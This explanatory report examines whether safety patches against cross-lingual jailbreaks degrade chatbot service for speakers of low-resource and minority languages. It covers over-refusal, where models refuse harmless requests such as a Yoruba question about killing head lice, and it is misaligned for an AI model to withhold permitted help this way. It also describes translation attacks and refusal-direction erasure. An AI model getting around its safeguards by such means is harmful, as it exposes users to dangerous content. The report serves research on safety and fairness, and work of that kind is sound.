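# Do safety patches against cross-lingual attacks degrade AI service for minority-language speakers?

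## The attacks, the patches and what counts as worse service

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a huge body of text to continue text, answer questions and translate. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for a bomb recipe or a fraud scheme. They have done most of this safety training in English. But the models have also learned many other languages, and have often complied with requests in Zulu or Bengali that they refuse in English. Translating a harmful request into another language to avoid a refusal is called a cross-lingual attack. These attacks have worked best in low-resource languages, which have little digital text for a model to learn from.

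Developers respond with safety patches, meaning any change to a model or service that is supposed to stop these attacks. But most people who write to a chatbot in Zulu want something harmless, such as help with a letter or advice about a child's fever. A patch that makes the system more cautious in Zulu may deprive them of answers they would otherwise have got. Few researchers have directly measured whether this happens, or whether Zulu speakers lose more than English speakers do, and much of the evidence that looks relevant is about a related but different question.

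### Why English safety training transfers poorly

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict web text in many languages, then train it on examples of good and bad answers, including refusals. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) traces multilingual jailbreaks to this sequence, because the later safety training is done mainly in English and does not properly regulate the abilities the model gained in other languages during pretraining. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) uses the term "mismatched generalization" for the same problem, in which a model has capabilities in a domain that its safety training does not extend to.

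*All Languages Matter* (2023) found some evidence that safety learned in English carries over to other languages, but not enough to make safety work in those languages unnecessary. A more recent experiment suggests why the carryover is incomplete. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) examined the internal activations of three open models, the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer, for requests in 23 languages. In languages such as Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba, the activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but the signal was weaker and often fell below the level at which the model refuses. The three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

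Translating safety data does not always make a model safer. *The Language Barrier* (2024) translated a well-known English data set and found that training on the versions in high-resource languages made harmful answers rarer, but training on those in low-resource languages brought little or no improvement. Other attempts, described in the next few paragraphs, have gone better, but this result suggests that a model with a poor grasp of a language may also learn poorly from training in it.

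### Two studies from 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard English test set, into twelve languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, translated the replies back into English and labelled each one by hand as complying, refusing or unclear. In English, GPT-4 complied less than 1% of the time. The paper's headline figure for low-resource languages is 79%.

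That number counts an instruction as a success for the attacker if it got through in at least one of four languages. Taken singly, attacks in Zulu succeeded 53% of the time, Scots Gaelic 43%, Hmong 29% and Guarani 16%. By the same combined count, a group of mid-resource languages reached 22% and a group of high-resource languages 11%, so the gap is real by either measure. Hmong and Guarani scored low because about two thirds of GPT-4's replies in those languages were unclear, not because it refused. Often it only identified the language or translated the request into English.

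To find out who is at risk, Deng and colleagues collected 315 harmful prompts and had native speakers translate them into nine languages. They ran two versions of the test on GPT-4 and the model behind ChatGPT. In the "intentional" version, they added an English instruction, popular online at the time, designed to stop a model from refusing. In the "unintentional" version, they sent only the translated prompts, to imitate a user who writes in their own language without trying to get around the model's safeguards.

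Without the added instruction, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 14.9% of the prompts in low-resource languages and 4.3% in high-resource ones. For GPT-4 the figures were 10.2% and 3.6%. ChatGPT's rate in Bengali was 28%, far above the average. With the added instruction, language made much less difference. ChatGPT answered unsafely 72% of the time in English and 81% on average in the other languages.

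Every prompt in the set was harmful by design, so the 14.9% does not measure how often a Bengali speaker gets a bad answer in daily use. It does show that the gap can affect people other than attackers. Someone in distress who asks about self-harm in Swahili may get instructions where an English speaker would get a refusal. A patch that closes the gap therefore protects Swahili speakers as well as inconveniencing them, and any assessment of the patch has to consider both effects.

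Deng and colleagues also built one of the earliest patches. They wrote 50 English question-and-answer pairs, three in ten of them about unsafe requests, had ChatGPT translate these into the nine languages, and trained ChatGPT on the resulting 500. Unsafe answers fell from 10.2% to 4.0% in the unintentional test and from 81% to 60% in the intentional one. As they raised the share of safety examples from none to all, the model became safer but did worse on two ordinary tests of reasoning and common sense. They suspected the decline came from the answers in the safety examples, most of which declined the request and briefly explained why. Their usefulness score averages English with the other languages, so it doesn't show which languages' speakers got worse service.

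OpenAI has long since replaced the models in both studies, so their measurements are out of date. However, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that non-English safeguards still tended to lag slightly behind English ones.

### Low-resource and minority languages

"Low-resource" describes how much text a language has, while "minority" describes its speakers' position in a country. Deng and colleagues counted a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for pretraining. By that rule, Bengali is low-resource, with about 285 million native speakers, and so is Javanese, with tens of millions. Catalan is a minority language in Spain but has newspapers, broadcasters and plenty of digital text. Scots Gaelic is both minority and low-resource. Bengali is the majority language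 in Bangladesh and a minority language in India, but a model's command of it is the same in both countries.

Even grouping languages by the amount of text available depends on where one draws the line. Yong and colleagues put Bengali in the middle group. Aziz and colleagues counted Polish as high-resource, while Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) counted it as low-resource in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, which compared European languages with one another. Two papers that both report a loss "in low-resource languages" may therefore concern quite different groups of people.

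Researchers nearly always choose languages by how much text is available in them, so most of the evidence applies to minority-language speakers only when their language also has little text. Catalan is a minority language with a lot of text, so its speakers should mostly avoid harm from patches that do damage because the model knows a language poorly. But a patch that relies on a list of supported languages could still harm them if Catalan is not on the list.

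### Four kinds of patch

*Safety training* changes the model itself. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on example answers. In preference optimization, they train it on pairs of answers to favour the better one in each pair; the common method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. Krasnodębska and colleagues, for instance, prepared harmful questions in twelve European languages, each with a refusal as the better answer and a harmful reply as the worse. Such training can alter the model's behaviour in any conversation, including harmless ones.

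A *classifier filter*, or guard model, is a separate model that labels messages or answers safe or unsafe so that the service can block the unsafe ones. The main model is unchanged, so a harmless request that passes the filter gets the same answer as before. The filter harms ordinary users when it wrongly blocks harmless messages or answers, which happens more often as developers tune it to miss fewer attacks. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes several filters made for particular regions, including one for Southeast Asian languages and one for Singapore's mixture of English and local languages.

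*Input translation* first translates the user's message into English. Some designs use the English version only for screening, and the model answers the original message. A mistranslation can then cause a wrong screening decision but can't garble the answer. Other designs have the model answer in English and then translate its reply back, so translation errors can affect both the message and the reply. That may still be better than having the model answer directly in a language it handles badly.

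*Language-triggered refusal* is based on the language of a request, regardless of its content. A program identifies the language, and the service declines to answer, asks the user to write in English, or passes the message to a more restricted model. This takes few resources and stops attacks in that language as long as the identification works. It also affects every harmless user who writes in that language. An experiment would only need to measure how much they lose, which depends on how good the service was in that language before.

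A company can combine these, and an outsider who receives a refusal usually cannot tell which of them produced it.

### What can happen to a harmless request

Suppose someone asks, in Yoruba, how to kill head lice. The request is harmless, though it contains the Yoruba verb for "kill". The model may answer well, misunderstand the question, or understand it but answer poorly. It may refuse, which is a false refusal, or "over-refusal" in many papers. A filter may block the message or the reply. The model may also answer in the wrong language, most likely English.

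Apart from the good answer, all of these are bad service for the user, but patches do not cause all of them. In some of the unclear replies that Yong and colleagues collected, GPT-4 took a request for a "script", meaning a computer program, as a request for a stage play. The machine translation or GPT-4's weak command of the language may have caused the mistake. The paper does not settle which, but neither is a safety measure. *The Language Barrier* likewise attributed less relevant replies in low-resource languages to the models' limited ability to follow instructions in them. People who write in these languages would get worse answers even if developers had never trained models to refuse anything.

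At the other extreme, a filter's block is entirely due to the filter. The remaining outcomes can come from either source. A model may already refuse some harmless requests before anyone patches it. An answer in the wrong language may reflect a poor grasp of the right one, but Krasnodębska and colleagues found that some of their smaller models switched language more often after safety training than before. Safety training can also lead to thin answers. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared models with and without their safety training and found that the safety-trained ones often gave less useful information even when they didn't refuse.

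To tell whether the patch caused a bad answer, we need to know what the same system would have done without it. Examining the answer more closely does not help much.

### The measure that would settle it

For false refusals, the comparison looks like this. Let R be the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Then the extra burden that a patch puts on speakers of language L is

(R after the patch in L − R before it in L) − (R after the patch in English − R before it in English).

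Economists call this a difference in differences. The first bracket removes problems that service in language L already had before the patch. Subtracting the second bracket removes the effect the patch had on all users. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Invented false-refusal rates | Before the patch | After the patch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language L | 10% | 19% | +9 points |
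| English | 4% | 7% | +3 points |

The measure gives 9 − 3 = 6 percentage points. For every thousand harmless requests in each language, speakers of L lost sixty more answers because of the patch than English speakers did. A researcher who tested only the patched model would find 19% for L and 7% for English, and might wrongly attribute the whole twelve-point gap to the patch, when half of it existed before.

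The nine points matter in their own right because they show how much worse the service became for speakers of L. If English had also risen by nine, the measure would be zero, but only because service had worsened equally in both languages, and speakers of L would be no better off. The first bracket alone shows whether a patch degrades service in a language, while the whole expression shows whether it does so unequally. The same subtraction works for wrong-language answers or any other countable outcome. It assumes that the test requests mean the same thing in both languages and that whoever labels the replies is equally reliable in both, which is hard to achieve for Hmong.

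Of the four quantities, most studies report only the rate after safety training in the language under test, sometimes with the same rate in English. Many papers on attacks, including the one by Yong and colleagues, report none of the four because they send no harmless requests. Yoon and colleagues made the same complaint about earlier evaluations, which typically compare languages on a single safety-trained model and so cannot separate the effect of the training from the model's weakness in the language.

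Their own study comes closest to the measure. It compared released models with copies whose internal weights had been edited to remove the tendency to refuse. On one set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Google's Gemma 3 refused 22% in English and 53% in Vietnamese, while the edited copy refused none in either language. The extra burden for Vietnamese was therefore 31 points, though other model families showed much smaller gaps, some in the opposite direction. The comparison also covers a model's safety training as a whole rather than a single patch, and Vietnamese has far more digital text than the languages that attackers have found most useful. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) comes nearer on both counts. It reports false-refusal rates in dozens of languages, including low-resource ones, before and after a specific course of safety training.

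## What error rates and model internals predict

How much a patch degrades service for harmless users should depend on how well the system tells their requests from harmful ones. Suppose the system scores each request by how dangerous it seems and refuses any that score above a threshold. Refusing a harmless request is a false alarm, and answering a harmful one is a miss. Classifier filters work this way by design. A chat model has no explicit score, but researchers who study activations often describe its refusals in the same terms, as Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra do in *Minionese* (2026).

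### One threshold, two languages

This example uses invented numbers. In English, the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The scores of harmful requests follow the same curve centred on 3. The developer puts the threshold halfway between, at 1.5. The system refuses harmless requests that score at least 1.5 standard deviations above their average, which is 6.7% of them. By symmetry, it misses 6.7% of harmful requests.

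In a low-resource language, the model picks up fewer signs of harm, so scores for harmful requests follow N(1.5,1), while scores for harmless ones still follow N(0,1). The threshold of 1.5 is now the mean score for harmful requests, so the system misses half of them. Ordinary speakers notice no change, because their false-alarm rate is still 6.7%.

Then someone publishes the attack, and the developer wants to match the English catch rate of 93.3% in this language. Doing so by moving the threshold means placing it at 0, which is 1.5 standard deviations below the centre of the harmful curve. That is also the centre of the harmless curve, so the system now refuses half of all harmless requests.

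| | Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.5 | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| Low-resource language, before the patch | 1.5 | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| Low-resource language, after the patch | 0 | 93.3% | 50.0% |

Since nothing changed in English, the extra burden on speakers of the language is 43.3 percentage points. A threshold of 0.75 would be a compromise that catches 77.3% of attacks and refuses 22.7% of harmless requests, but no threshold matches English on both rates. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) shows that, in general, equal catch rates require a separate threshold for each group. It also shows that a system with equal catch rates and equal false-alarm rates can do no better for anyone than for the group whose cases it is worst at telling apart. A company that insisted on both would have to deliberately make its English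 service worse.

The same trade-off appears in systems unrelated to safety. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Navya, 2026) describes a program that sorts news by topic in 16 languages spoken in Africa and passes articles to a person when its confidence is low. With one threshold for all languages, only 79.5% of its automatic labels for Somali articles were correct. A separate Somali threshold raised that to 94.4%, but the share of Somali articles passed to a person rose from 9.5% to 42.9%. A newsroom can pay someone to read those articles, whereas a chatbot usually just refuses requests that fall on the wrong side of its threshold.

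### How many harmless requests per attack

Because most requests are harmless, lowering the threshold refuses many more harmless requests than attacks, which percentages alone don't show. If a million requests in the low-resource language include 1,000 attacks, the other 999,000 are harmless. Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 0 then stops about 433 more attacks and refuses about 433,000 more harmless requests, or 999 for each extra attack stopped.

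The move adds 43.3 points to both rates, so the number of harmless requests refused per extra attack stopped equals the number of harmless requests per attack in the traffic. That is 99 if one request in 100 is an attack, and 9,999 if one in 10,000 is. The first half of the move, from 1.5 to 0.75, adds about 584 refusals of harmless requests per extra attack stopped, while the second half adds about 1,709. Closing the last few points to reach exact parity with English therefore requires the most refusals of harmless requests per extra attack stopped.

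Outsiders rarely know what share of the traffic in a given language consists of attacks, and it may differ from the share in English. If a chatbot has few Zulu-speaking users and Zulu is a well-known way around its refusals, attacks could make up a much larger share of its Zulu traffic. The patch would then refuse fewer legitimate requests for each attack it stopped, but each Zulu speaker would still face the same 50% chance of a refusal.

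Researchers in other fields know this problem well. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools for predicting violent crime, shows that if 1% of cases are real, a tool must be 99 times as likely to flag a real case as a false one for half its warnings to be right. The patched system in the example is only 1.9 times as likely to refuse a harmful request as a harmless one. At one attack per thousand requests, about one refusal in 536 would stop an attack. In computer security, Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that detecting intruders requires a very low false-alarm rate, and Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complained that researchers still had no clear idea how low.

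Even in the English half of the example, only one refusal in 73 stops an attack. A usable product must separate ordinary requests from attacks much better than this.

### Better separation and a compressed scale

Lowering the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Moving the curves further apart reduces both. A developer might do this with more training text in the language or better examples of harmful and harmless requests. The next table shows how the errors change with the distance between the curves' centres.

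| Distance between the curves | Rate of each error, threshold halfway | Harmless requests refused if 93.3% of attacks must be caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| 1.5 | 22.7% | 50.0% |
| 2.0 | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| 2.5 | 10.6% | 15.9% |
| 3.0 | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Error rates depend on the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, so a patch could cause far fewer errors. Suppose that harmful requests in the low-resource language still centre on 1.5, but both curves are half as wide. The English threshold again misses half of all attacks, but a threshold of 0.75 gives 6.7% errors of each kind, the same as in English. The model had separated the requests as well as it did in English, but on a compressed scale, and the developer was using the wrong threshold.

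Attack success rates alone cannot distinguish these cases, since the rate is 50% in both. If the scale is compressed, a patch can bring both error rates for the language to the same level as English. If the curves overlap, lowering the threshold must leave the language's speakers with more false refusals than English speakers get. So we need to know which case real models resemble.

To correct even a compressed scale, the developer needs labelled examples in the language to find the new threshold. Vangala and Navya found that 100 to 200 examples were enough for their news program. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) found that, on other classification tasks, thresholds chosen for each language from 83 or 156 examples still exceeded the allowed error rate in 47% of trials, compared with 69% for the English threshold.

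### Refusal directions

One can treat a model's activations for a request as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers average the points for many harmful requests, average the points for many harmless ones, and subtract:

r = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests)

The result is an arrow from the harmless cluster to the harmful one. The arrow is a *refusal direction* if removing it from the activations makes the model stop refusing and adding it makes the model refuse more. A request's position along this direction gives a score much like the one in the example.

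Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, looked for refusal directions in 14 languages. They machine-translated English prompts, computed each direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, and tested it on 572 other harmful requests. Erasing the English direction made models comply much more often in the other languages too. For example, it raised the share of harmful Yoruba requests that Google's Gemma 2 complied with from 57% to 87%. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, and the directions for different languages were roughly parallel. The models seem to refuse through much the same mechanism in all these languages.

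Wang and colleagues found that language models separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly internally in German, Thai, Yoruba and Chinese than in English. They measured the separation with the silhouette score, which is near 0 when two groups of points are mixed together and approaches 1 when they are compact and far apart. In Meta's Llama 3.1, the score was 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.32 in the other four languages. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed a similar drop, and Gemma 2 a small one. The harmful requests that the models answered lay between the harmful and harmless clusters, as one would expect if the distributions of harmful and harmless requests overlap.

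However, the score is only a rough guide to safety. Llama's score was higher in Yoruba than in German, yet it complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the harmful Yoruba requests forming a tight cluster, which raises the score even when the cluster is close to the harmless one.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study, so Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated it with three more: Belarusian, Tajik, and Bashkir, a Turkic minority language of Russia with about 1.1 million native speakers. Ivanova machine-translated the same prompts, sent them to one model, a larger version of Qwen 2.5, and used an automatic classifier to judge whether the model complied.

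| Language | Harmful requests answered | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |

Compliance rises steadily as separation falls, except in the last two rows. The differences in separation are too large to be sampling noise. The 95% confidence interval is 0.345 to 0.377 for English and 0.045 to 0.061 for Bashkir.

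Ivanova then added the English refusal direction to the model's activations, which amounts to a crude patch. Compliance with harmful requests fell to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The effects of directions computed from the low-resource languages varied just as much. Erasing the Belarusian direction made the model comply with 93% of harmful requests in English, while erasing the Bashkir one left English compliance almost unchanged at 6%. The model apparently has no clear Bashkir refusal direction, at least in the layer Ivanova examined. Ivanova doesn't report how many harmless requests the model refused after the English direction was added, so we don't know how much the patch would degrade service in Bashkir and Tajik.

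The true separation may be better than these scores suggest. Ivanova measured all the languages at the layer that worked best for English, but the Bashkir direction matched the English one most closely several layers later, and the Tajik one several layers earlier. Poor translations would also blur the clusters, and Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of any of the three target languages, checked the translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

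Both studies, however, used an easy test. Their harmless prompts came from a collection of everyday instructions, which differ from the harmful prompts in topic as well as in danger. Ifebi and colleagues made the test harder by writing a harmless version of each of 385 harmful prompts, such as a letter encouraging support for a group in place of one inciting violence against it. They translated the pairs into 17 other languages and trained simple classifiers on the activations of three models to tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. They report AUC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC stayed at 0.85 or above for languages with at least moderate resources, but in the later layers it fell close to 0.5 for Yoruba and Zulu.

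The invented English curves have an AUC of 0.98, and the invented low-resource curves have an AUC of 0.86. Aziz and colleagues measured AUCs above 0.85 in most of their 23 languages, using everyday harmless prompts. So the example's overlap is realistic for some languages, too pessimistic for others, and too optimistic for Yoruba and Zulu when the harmless requests closely resemble harmful ones.

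### Steering a model towards refusal

Some researchers have tried to repair refusals by changing a model's activations while it runs, with side effects ranging from almost none to severe. Aziz and colleagues compared several of these methods in six low-resource languages, using the same data for each method. AdaSteer, an existing method they adapted for the test, raised Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests in Sinhala from 40.9% to 86.0%, but it also raised the rate for harmless requests from 4.8% to 92.2%.

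Their own method first classifies the request, using a threshold set with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the language, and pushes the model towards refusal only if the request looks harmful. In Sinhala, this raised the refusal rate to 64.2% for harmful requests and 8.0% for harmless ones. Across all three models and six languages, the rate rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful requests and from 9.9% to 12.7% for harmless ones. At one attack per thousand requests, about 120 more harmless requests are refused for each extra attack stopped. That is far fewer than 999, but the harmless prompts were again everyday ones.

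Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, got a better result with harmless twins in Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. In Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, the model's internal signal for harm pointed nearly the same way as in English but was only about 60 to 65% as strong, which fits the idea of a compressed scale. When they strengthened the signal at every step of the reply, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had been answering (confidence interval 50 to 78%) and only 4% of the harmless ones (1 to 13%). The samples were small, and these languages have much more digital text than Bashkir, so the result may not carry over to languages that barely appear in a model's training data.

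### From a direction to a size

The example puts all harmless requests on one bell curve, but real requests aren't distributed that way. A request for a bread recipe will almost never be refused at any sensible threshold, but a question about killing head lice might be. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) found that models are most likely to refuse harmless prompts whose activations lie close to those of harmful ones.

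Far fewer harmless requests are refused for each additional attack caught if most harmless requests score well below the threshold. If only 5% of harmless requests in the low-resource language have scores that follow N(0,1), and the other 95% are plainly innocent and follow N(−3,1), lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 0 still raises the catch rate from 50% to 93.3%, but the share of all harmless requests refused rises only from 0.3% to 2.6%. At one attack per thousand requests, the number of extra harmless requests refused per additional attack caught drops from 999 to about 53. Nearly all of these refusals affect speakers who ask about subjects such as lice, medicines or self-defence, and half of those requests are now refused. Other departures from the example increase the number of refusals per attack caught, for instance when a filter has learned to give higher scores to everything written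 in a particular script.

In theory, therefore, a stricter threshold refuses more harmless requests where the curves overlap, and the greater the overlap, the more it refuses. Whether a particular product refuses one harmless Yoruba request in fifty or one in two depends on its traffic, its patches and its real scores, none of which we can derive from a bell curve.

Commercial models do not reliably show the expected pattern of more unsafe answers in low-resource languages than in English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) sent the harmful prompts that Deng and colleagues had collected to commercial models in 61 configurations. Many of these were the same model with different randomness settings. In 22 configurations, unsafe answers were more common in English than in low-resource languages. Across all configurations of xAI's Grok,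 the rate of unsafe answers was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

Grok may recognise harm better in Bengali, or it may just refuse more prompts of every kind in that language. The test can't show which, because most of the prompts are harmful and the scoring counts every refusal as safe, even when the prompt is harmless. When Zhang and colleagues had another model rate the 315 prompts, it judged 45 of them harmless or mostly harmless, and at least one asked how to stop criminals from using the user's credit card details online.

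## Tests of released models on harmless requests

The most direct way to look for worse service is to send harmless requests in several languages to a model as its developer released it and count the refusals. This gives only the two "after" rates in the difference-in-differences measure, so it can show that Yoruba speakers get more refusals than English speakers, but not how many of those refusals a patch caused.

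Test results depend as much on the choice of requests as on the choice of languages. Models refuse few everyday requests but many more harmless ones that sound dangerous. The languages with the highest refusal rates in one kind of test often don't have the highest rates in the other.

### Everyday requests in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues made the broadest comparison, extending the machine-translated prompts of Wang and colleagues to 23 languages. In each language, they tested small versions of Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 on 500 harmless requests from Alpaca, an English collection of everyday instructions, and 572 harmful requests from three English safety tests. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to identify refusals.

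| Share refused (%) | Harmless, Qwen 2.5 | Harmless, Gemma 2 | Harmless, Llama 3.1 | Harmful, average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 93.4 |
| Ten high-resource languages | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 87.9 |
| Seven medium-resource languages | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 78.9 |
| Swahili | 9.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 49.2 |
| Amharic | 5.4 | 14.4 | 7.0 | 29.0 |
| Burmese | 8.4 | 3.8 | 8.0 | 41.5 |
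| Khmer | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 50.1 |
| Sinhala | 11.6 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 49.8 |
| Yoruba | 39.8 | 30.4 | 9.8 | 43.6 |

Aziz and colleagues call the failure selective because the models often answered harmful requests in low-resource languages while still answering most harmless ones. That description is fair, and the results show that the models weren't refusing every request they had trouble processing. But they also refused harmless requests more often, at an average rate of 9.9% in the six low-resource languages compared with 1.1% in high-resource ones. Speakers of the low-resource languages therefore got about 88 more refusals per thousand harmless requests, from models that were also much easier to attack in those languages.

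Yoruba accounts for much of this. Without it, the low-resource average is 6.5%. Qwen refused 39.8% of harmless Yoruba requests and 43.5% of harmful ones, so its refusals barely distinguished between the two. In Amharic, it refused slightly more harmless requests (5.4%) than harmful ones (4.4%). Gemma refused fewer harmless requests in Swahili than in English. The amount of text in a language is therefore a poor predictor of how often a particular model will refuse harmless requests in that language.

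Some of these refusals may have nothing to do with safety. GPT-4o mini's instructions were to count any reply that clearly declined the request without giving useful content, whatever the reason. An apology for not understanding Yoruba would therefore count as a refusal. The reason makes little difference to the user, but no safety patch caused that refusal and removing one would not fix it.

The size of the gap also depends on the judge. Aziz and colleagues had people check 600 of GPT-4o mini's labels in the six low-resource languages, and they agreed with 92.5% of them. In most of the disagreements, GPT-4o mini had labelled a reply as a refusal and the human annotators had not. It did this for 32 of the 473 replies that the annotators considered non-refusals, or 6.8%. That error rate is about as high as the 6.5% refusal rate published for harmless requests in the low-resource languages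 other than Yoruba. The true rate for harmless requests could therefore be well below the published one, although the check pooled replies to harmful and harmless requests, and most of the errors may have been on the harmful ones.

Aziz and colleagues also relabelled the replies with a second judge, Qwen3Guard, a guard model that supports four of the six low-resource languages. This raised the average refusal rate on harmless requests from 5.9% to 13.1% in those four languages and from 1.1% to 2.5% in the high-resource languages. The gap between the two groups, in percentage points, was about twice as large with Qwen3Guard as with the first judge.

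The three models are closer to an unpatched state than a patched one, because they still answered more than half of the harmful requests in low-resource languages despite any safety training they had received. A developer patching them would start from a false-refusal rate in those languages that was already higher than in English.

Commercial models have done much better on ordinary questions. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical knowledge, counted outright refusals by four of them in nine languages, with 400 open-ended questions in each language. GPT-4o refused none in English, six (1.5%) in Swahili and eight (2%) in Zulu. Across all nine languages, the newer GPT-5.4 refused about two of the 3,600 questions, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The count leaves out vague or mistaken answers, and exam-style questions are more clearly worded than the ones people ask in real life. Still, these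 figures make it unlikely that commercial models routinely refuse health questions in African languages.

### Harm that a model detects but does not act on

The better a model still separates attacks from harmless requests in Khmer internally, the more attacks a patch can stop without refusing harmless requests, as in the bell-curve example.

To test this, Aziz and colleagues first computed a direction for harm from activations in the ten high-resource languages, using the method described earlier for refusal directions. They then erased this direction to check that the models relied on it. Refusals of harmful requests in those languages fell almost to zero in Qwen and below 15% in Gemma and Llama.

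They then scored requests in the other languages along the same direction and found the weakened signal described earlier. Harmful requests still tended to score higher than harmless ones, even in languages where the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful requests, but often not high enough to trigger a refusal. When the researchers added more of the direction to Qwen's activations, the model began to refuse again, and it needed more of it in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

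Amharic is the clearest case. Qwen refused only 4.4% of harmful Amharic requests, yet the classifier in the researchers' steering method, which reads Qwen's activations, marked 83.6% of them as harmful. Even when the researchers pushed the activations towards refusal for every marked request, Qwen still answered 52.1% of all the harmful requests. The activations therefore contained most of the information needed to detect harm, and much of the failure occurred between detecting harm and refusing.

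After the same treatment, 93.7% of the harmful requests Gemma still answered were ones the classifier had mistaken for harmless. Better calibration might catch many of those, but it would do little for Qwen, where 67.8% of the remaining failures occurred even though the classifier had correctly detected the harm. So a patch that works well in one model may do little in another, even for the same language.

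Prompts machine-translated from English may still resemble English, which could explain the signal. Aziz and colleagues therefore tested their classifiers on IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts that native speakers wrote or edited in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. With one harmful and one harmless example for calibration, the best classifiers reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on harmful and on harmless prompts) of about 90% for Qwen and Gemma and 71% for Llama. The unmodified models had refused only 6% to 16% of those harmful prompts.

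The harmless prompts in that test were still translated everyday instructions, however, so a classifier could do well by telling weapons from recipes. When Ifebi and colleagues used harmless prompts worded almost like the harmful ones, the separation between the two nearly vanished in the later layers for Yoruba and Zulu. There is therefore good evidence that these models hold enough information to refuse more attacks without refusing requests for recipes. The evidence is much weaker for harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as the one about head lice.

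### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Several teams have tested this harder kind of request. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contains 45,000 prompts in 12 languages: English, Russian, Chinese, Vietnamese, Czech, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Hungarian, Serbian, Malay and Bengali. Some came from forums and social media in the language itself. The researchers translated the rest from English and adapted many of them to local names, laws and customs. Four language models and human reviewers graded each prompt by severity, with the lowest grade for harmless prompts that a model might mistake for risky ones.

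In their checks of sampled prompts that a language model had translated, reviewers found errors in 71% of the Bengali prompts and 36% of the Malay ones before any correction. After rounds of correction by models and people, the rates fell to 12% and 3%. Such errors may affect the results of any study that relies on translation, because a garbled harmless question may get a refusal that the original would not have got.

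Ning and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their "oversensitivity rate" is the average of two measures. The first is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. They identified refusals with a keyword search and a small language model. The second is how often the model wrongly picks a harmless prompt when asked to pick out the unsafe ones from a set of five. Chatbot users don't normally ask for that second task, so a high oversensitivity rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model often refuses harmless requests.

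On a combined score for unsafe behaviour, where lower is safer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 14.0 in English, 7.0 in Arabic and 5.9 in Thai. It was also highly oversensitive in Arabic and Thai, which Ning and colleagues suggest may reflect a lack of borderline examples in its safety training for those languages. A refusal threshold set too low would produce this pattern. In the two low-resource languages, Bengali and Malay, Claude scored 24.0 and 26.6, less safe than in English. If Anthropic's training made Claude overcautious in some languages, those were more likely to be Arabic and Thai than Bengali and Malay.

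*MORBench*, the test set from *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, contains 8,400 prompts in English, Chinese, French, Italian, German, Spanish and Japanese. None of these languages is low-resource. Mixtral, an open model, wrote toxic prompts in each language and then rewrote them as harmless ones that only sounded toxic. For each language and each of 12 topics, the researchers kept the 100 prompts whose activations suggested a refusal was most likely. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o checked the replies for refusals.

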